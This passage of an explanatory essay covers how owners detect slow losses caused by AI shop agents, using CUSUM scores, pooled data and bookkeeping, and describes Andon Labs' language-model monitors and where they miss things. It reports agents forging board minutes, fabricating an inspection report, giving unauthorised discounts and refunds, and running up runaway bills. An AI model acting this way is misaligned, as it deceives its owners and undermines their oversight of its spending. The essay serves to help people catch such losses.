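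Sales tend to come in good and bad spells. In the records behind AutoVend, a machine's unit sales on one day had a correlation of 0.21 with its sales the next day, after adjusting for weekday patterns. If daily shortfalls were correlated to the same degree, and the correlation faded from day to day, detection would take about 53% longer, so 33 days would become 51 and 300 days would become 460.

Not knowing what the average profit should be is a bigger problem. An owner could estimate it from the shop's past profits, but those also vary by chance. Detecting a 10-cent change would then take 7,200 sales before the change and 7,200 after it, which is more than three years of trade at 12 sales a day. Comparing with the past also works only if the agent started out well. Anthropic's first agent was giving discounts within its first month, so there was no good period to compare with.

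An owner can notice a loss sooner by comparing each sale with the list price of the same item. Much of the $2 variation comes from the mix of products, since a tungsten cube might earn $15 and a bag of chips 50 cents, and this comparison removes that part. If σ falls from $2 to 50 cents, a 10-cent shortfall stands out after 225 sales, when the loss totals $22.50. If the checkout records every discount as a discount, the owner can add up the discounts without using statistics.

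### A check that runs every week

Most owners check every week or so instead of waiting 300 days to check once. Each check is another chance to mistake bad luck for a real problem, so an owner who keeps applying the same test will eventually get a false alarm even if nothing is wrong with the shop.

The statistician E. S. Page dealt with this in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), a paper on industrial quality control. His rule, now known as CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), keeps a running score:

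new score = old score + this week's shortfall − k, or zero if that is negative

The allowance, k, is usually half the shortfall that the owner wants to catch. When the score passes a limit, h, somebody should investigate.

Suppose a shop makes 100 sales a week, so that the weekly total varies by about $20 by chance. The owner wants to catch a shortfall of 30 cents a sale, or $30 a week, and chooses k = $15 and h = $60. In the run below, the agent starts underpricing in week 4. A negative shortfall means the shop earned more than expected.

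| Week | Shortfall | Shortfall − $15 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$12 | −$27 | $0 |
| 2 | $22 | $7 | $7 |
| 3 | $5 | −$10 | $0 |
| 4 | $38 | $23 | $23 |
| 5 | $12 | −$3 | $20 |
| 6 | $41 | $26 | $46 |
| 7 | $24 | $9 | $55 |
| 8 | $36 | $21 | $76 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in the fifth week of underpricing, after a loss of $151. The worst single week is only $41 short, about twice the usual effect of luck, so an owner who judged each week separately might let all of them pass.

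Returning to zero stops a good spell from hiding a later bad one. If the owner kept a plain running total instead, and the shop was $200 ahead of its target when the underpricing began, nearly seven weeks of losses would pass before the total fell to zero.

With these settings, a shop with no shortfall would get a false alarm about once every nine years on average. A 30-cent shortfall would take about five weeks to catch, and a 10-cent shortfall about 40. Lowering the allowance to $5 and raising the limit to $140 cuts the 40 weeks to about 25, with a similar rate of false alarms, but the shop would still lose about $250 in that time.

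The score also doesn't show the cause. A supplier who raises prices sets off the same alarm as an agent who grants too many discounts, so somebody still has to read the receipts to find out which happened.

### What Andon Labs' monitors read

Andon Labs' monitoring, as the company described it in August 2025, worked differently because its main purpose was to catch misconduct. With only seven machines to watch, staff could read almost every exchange with customers. They couldn't read everything else the agents produced, such as reasoning, tool calls and messages to other agents, so Andon Labs used other language models to read it.

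One set of models monitored the shop agents and reported clear cases of harmful or unintended behaviour as they happened. To save money, Andon Labs gave each model only a short stretch of messages at a time. The stretches overlapped to keep related neighbouring messages together. Andon Labs acknowledged that these monitors lacked context and often couldn't tell whether an agent was telling the truth, so it also occasionally gave a reasoning model much longer stretches of the record and asked it to look for signs of misbehaviour.

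The company had a few other ways of finding out what its agents were doing. For example, it read the notes they wrote in a private space it had given them, although it had told them that nobody else could see these notes.

This design works for an offer to sell a MacBook for $5, since anyone who reads that message can see the problem. It works poorly for shop A's discounts, because a monitor reading 50 messages might see two discounts of $1.50, both for polite customers who gave a reason. Overlap doesn't help either, because it joins adjacent messages, and a repeated napkin order may come a week after the original.

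The longer reviews should do better, but probably not by much. An agent in Vending-Bench 2 writes 60 to 100 million tokens in a simulated year. If a real agent wrote as much and the reviewing model could read a million tokens at once, each review would cover four to six days. An order the agent repeated every week would usually appear only once per review. Even if all 200 discounts fell within one review, the model would have to add them up without being told to, since Andon Labs had asked it to look for misbehaviour.

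A short program that totals the discounts in the sales records would find shop A's loss more cheaply and reliably than either kind of monitor. The transcripts become useful afterwards, when they can help explain the loss. Sales records can show that margins fell by 10 cents in May, but not that the agent had started to believe a story about a loyalty scheme.

### Who noticed first

The published accounts usually mention who pointed a problem out, though they don't always make clear whether somebody else had spotted it earlier.

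| Trial | Trouble | Who noticed first, as far as anyone has reported |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Staff discount that covered nearly everybody | A customer |
| Project Vend, phase one | Coke Zero on sale next to free drinks | A customer |
| Andon Labs' office machines | The $1 Happy Hour | Apparently "Craig", whom the agent called a trusted adviser |
| Andon Labs' office machines | Email to MIT about licensing algorithms | A human reviewer |
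| Project Vend, phase two | Illegal onion contract | An employee |
| Project Vend, phase two | Refunds and credits in place of discounts | Anthropic |
| Wall Street Journal newsroom | Forged board minutes | The shop agent, before the chief-executive agent accepted them |
| Andon Café | Eggs without a stove | The baristas |
| Andon Market | 17 late arrivals in 23 shifts | Andon Labs, which asked the agent to look at the whole record |
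| Andon Market | Large unnecessary orders | Not reported |
| Bottleneck Labs' businesses | Spam and unrequested invoices | The people who received the emails |

Most of the people without access to the accounts noticed things that immediately looked wrong. A barista, for example, can tell that a café without a stove can't boil 120 eggs. But no customer could have seen the switch from discounts to refunds, and it took someone with the totals to find it.

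The agents rarely noticed first. When one did, with the forged minutes, it gave way after a conversation with its chief executive.

Problems at Andon Market were visible less than two weeks after it opened. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* describes large unnecessary orders and mistakes in the staff schedule. The founders already doubted the agent's claim that the store would turn a profit in three months.

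The table can't include any slow loss that nobody noticed, so it overstates how good people are at spotting losses.

### Agents that nobody is watching for fun

The trials had an unusual number of observers. By August 2025, Andon Labs' seven machines had more than 500 users and about $14,000 in sales, or roughly one user for every $28. Many of those users enjoyed trying to trick the agents. A slow loss could take longer to notice at a company that lets an agent order its office supplies, where one accountant may look at the total once a month.

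A loss can also be spread across so many customers that none has a reason to look into it. Suppose a software company's purchasing agent buys 12 items a day for each of 1,000 small shops and overpays by 10 cents an item. Each shop loses $1.20 a day and, on the earlier assumptions, would need 300 days of records to be sure of it. Together the shops lose $438,000 a year.

The software company could find the problem on the first day, because it handles 12,000 purchases a day and reaches 3,600 in about seven hours. Pooling data from m similar shops divides the waiting time by m. The total loss when the company detects the problem is still $360, but each of the 1,000 shops has lost only 36 cents.

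If the average sale at Andon Labs' machines was $3, the $14,000 came from about 4,700 sales, or roughly 670 per machine. That would be enough to detect a 30-cent shortfall at a typical machine, but detecting a 10-cent one would require pooling the records from all the machines.

Pooling works when the errors are in the same direction at every shop. That is likely if all the shops use the same model and instructions, and less likely for Andon Labs, which was using six models. If half the shops offer suppliers too much and the other half lose good deals by offering too little, the average offer can look fine. Pooling also doesn't cancel out bad luck that affects every shop at once. When the price of cocoa rises, every shop's chocolate margin falls in the same week, so a thousand shops provide little more evidence about the agent than one does.

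The software company has the records, but it also needs a reason to look. Its customers bear the loss, and it may not want to discover that its product overpays. A customer who suspects something has a reason to look but can see only one shop's records.

When the loss falls on outsiders, it doesn't appear in any of these records. Bottleneck Labs stopped its Qwen agent after people wrote in to complain about spam. The agents in that trial sent 2,797 emails, and if each took a minute to read and delete, the recipients lost about 47 hours in total. No recipient lost enough to justify an investigation, but one started a public thread on the forum Hacker News to ask whether anyone else was getting the same messages, a way to pool data without the sender's help.

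### The losses that made the news

The best-documented financial losses from working agents in 2026 were fast ones. In one case, a financial company's agent was correcting anomalies in the accounts when it came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to repair the record and made more than 15,000 paid requests in under an hour, running up a $50,000 bill. Churchill (2026) describes the case in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* and attributes it to Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultants. Pogorelec (2026) also reports it in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

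Each request cost about $3.33, so this loss was also made up of many small amounts. But no competent manager would approve the same failing repair 15,000 times, and the speed of the loss made it easy to catch automatically. The agent was spending at least $14 a second, so a firm $100 limit would have stopped it within about seven seconds.

*AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes a loss of $6,531 that built up over a day in May. An agent meant to scan a hobbyists' network rented five very large servers from Amazon, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. Its owner had set no spending limit and asked for donations to cover the bill, which Amazon later reduced to $1,894. As in shop C, one mistake kept adding charges, but here the bill grew by more than $270 an hour, so the owner soon noticed.

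A third loss lasted a weekend. Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the billing company Maxio, was at dinner when he discovered that an agent had used $1,000 of tokens (Lichtenberg, 2026, *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*). He found it annoying but not serious. The agent paid from a prepaid balance, which seemed to limit its spending but in fact topped itself up with another $1,000 whenever it ran out (Churchill, 2026, *The token wallet that refilled itself*).

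Clear cases of slow losses are harder to find. Two candidates appear in Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, a short summary of a CNBC article by Barbara Booth about small AI errors that grow over weeks or months. In one, a drinks manufacturer's system failed to recognise its products in their holiday labels and produced too many cans. In the other, a customer-service agent gave unauthorised refunds to get good reviews, which sounds like something Anthropic's shop agents would have done. The summary doesn't include amounts, dates or who found the problems, so it is impossible to tell how slow either loss was.

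The shortage of examples is weak evidence that slow losses are rare. A loss reaches the news only if somebody notices it, traces it to the agent and is willing to talk about it. Suppose that 100 companies suffer a fast loss and 100 suffer a slow one. If the companies notice 95 of the fast losses and trace 90 to the agent, and one in ten of those becomes public, there will be nine news stories. If they notice only 20 of the slow losses and trace ten to the agent, and one in fifty of those becomes public, the expected number of stories is 0.2. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones were similar, almost all the news stories would be about fast losses even if both kinds were equally common.

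Somebody searching the OECD's incident database for financial losses could easily miss two AI-run businesses that were losing money. OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026) mentions inefficiency but concentrates on workers' rights and well-being. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists the San Francisco store for false statements, surveillance and an attempt to hire somebody in Afghanistan.

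### What a spending limit can't stop

Much of the advice that followed these cases concerns limits. Churchill wants a limit that stops the agent, because a dashboard helps only if somebody is watching it. Gutierrez (2026), in *AI Agents Are Spending. Are CFOs in Control?*, a brief from the consultancy Bain, warns that financial controls are struggling to keep up with agents that make spending decisions in real time. Bain has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells advice to finance departments, but the warning fits the three fast losses, at least two of which happened without an effective limit.

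Spending limits do little to prevent slow losses. A limit on purchases doesn't affect shop A's discounts. The Stockholm café's agent overspent on purchases, but its payments to suppliers averaged only about $250 a day over two months. A limit low enough to prevent the overspending might also have stopped the café from restocking after a busy weekend.

A daily limit does provide a worst case. If an agent can't spend more than $100 a day and somebody reviews the accounts every 30 days, it can't waste more than $3,000 on purchases between reviews. The owner can choose the limit and the time between reviews together, and halving either one halves the most the agent can waste.

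According to Virtuwise's summary, the experts in CNBC's article also want people to supervise patterns of performance instead of approving individual actions. A CUSUM score is one way to do that, but it can't replace approvals, because a pattern that takes five weeks to appear would come too late to stop an agent that spends $50,000 in an hour.

### Whether ordinary bookkeeping is enough

A shopkeeper might object that this problem isn't new. Businesses have always had generous sales staff, forgetful buyers and thieves, and they use monthly accounts, stock counts and margin reports to deal with them. An agent's mistakes should show up in the same records.

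Ordinary accounts would have revealed most of the losses in the trials. Shop A's discounts would appear as a single line of $300 in the monthly accounts. A margin report by product would have put the shop's hats, which sold at a loss of about 50%, at the bottom of the list. A report on slow-moving stock would have found the 2,158 unsold units in AutoVend. The café paid its suppliers about $1.67 for every dollar of sales, when a third of a dollar would have been reasonable. Buying the initial stock would have explained some of that in the first weeks, but an accountant would have questioned it by the end of the first month. Errors of this size can be detected without a formula, and several of these businesses would have done better if they had used an ordinary bookkeeper and followed the bookkeeper's advice.

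Bookkeeping is less useful for finding missed sales, such as the Irn-Bru that Anthropic's agent could have sold for $100. The best agent in AutoVend missed out on about 30 yuan per machine per day through poor pricing, but its accounts would have shown a large and growing profit. Finding that loss requires comparing prices, for example by charging a different price in some machines for a month.

How soon an owner notices a slow loss also depends on who keeps the books. Andon Labs asked an agent running on the model gpt-oss-20b for the latest monthly safety inspection report. No report existed, so the agent made one up, with a date, a link and a note about minor wear on the cabinet's hinges. An owner who asks an agent like that for last month's margins may get figures that are just as convincing but also invented. The figures should come from the bank, the checkout software and a person who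 counts the stock, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit them.

Finally, a monthly report helps only if its reader is interested enough to follow up on it. The report for each of the 1,000 shops with the overpaying purchasing agent would show an extra $36 in costs. The entry would be correct and easy to find, but an accountant would probably charge more than $36 to look into it.
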